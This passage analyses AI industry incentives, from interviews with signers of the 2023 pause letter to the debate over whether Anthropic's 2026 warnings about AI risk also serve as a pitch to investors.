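Interviews from 2023 give a fuller account of what people thought was driving the race. That March, the Future of Life Institute published a letter asking every laboratory for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Struckman and Kupiec (2023) emailed 143 early signers for *Why They're Worried*, a paper written for a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). They received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 people. The sample is small, leans towards MIT and includes nobody who declined to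 sign.

Almost none of the signers expected a pause. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist, signed the letter even though he disagreed with nearly every line. Several signers blamed competition more than the people running the companies. Benjamin Kuipers said the companies feared that the winner would take everything and didn't trust one another to stop. Phillip Isola, who had spent a year at OpenAI, blamed "not just money but market and evolutionary forces and incentives toward power". Alessandro Perilli, a technology executive, emphasised ambition instead. He doubted that anyone with a once-in-a-lifetime chance to deliver artificial general intelligence would let a group of ethicists get in the way.

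No laboratory paused in response to the 2023 letter. Felstead attributes this to each company's doubt that the others would follow. But that explanation assumes the companies wanted to stop, and Amodei now says a pause made little sense in 2023. He argues that the models were then too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones, and compares slowing down at that point to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. If other leaders agreed with him, the letter's failure is weak evidence that competition kept the companies from pausing.

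### Whether the warnings are a sales pitch

In January 2026, Amodei published a long essay about the dangers of AI, "The Adolescence of Technology". Seventeen days later, Anthropic raised $30 billion from investors who valued it at $380 billion. The New Republic's *The AI Giants’ Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* argues that the essay served as a pitch to those investors. Calling a technology the most consequential in history warns the public, but it also tells investors that the technology is worth a fortune. A company that presents itself as the responsible one gains an advantage over its rivals, and a warning about China makes investing seem patriotic.

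Others share the suspicion. Quartz read the January essay partly as an attempt to position the company. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the computer scientist Mark Riedl accuses the big AI companies of jumping on a "hype train". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make the risks worse, but objects to letting a company set the pace when it is winning the race and preparing to sell its shares.

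The timing is weak evidence, because companies usually take longer than 17 days to arrange such a large investment. Amodei answers that Anthropic has studied the risks and asked for regulation since it began, even when people accused it of hype or of trying to capture its regulators. He also says it has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead. Outsiders can't verify most of this. But Anthropic also warned investors in its prospectus that safety measures could cost it revenue and slow its progress relative to competitors, and false statements in a prospectus can get a company into legal trouble.

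A warning can be both sincere and good for business, so a company's actions when caution costs money are more informative. Anthropic's record is mixed. It kept Mythos off the general market for about four months, but released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei called for slower progress.

The New Republic argues that sincerity wouldn't change much, because a company that tried to stop would lose employees to competitors, its value would collapse, its investors would sue, and China would carry on. The first three pressures come from markets and the fourth from a rival state. The value of a company's shares also affects insiders who might object. More than 600 current and former OpenAI employees recently sold shares worth $6.6 billion, or about $11 million each on average. People with that much to gain may find it easier to believe that their company should keep going.
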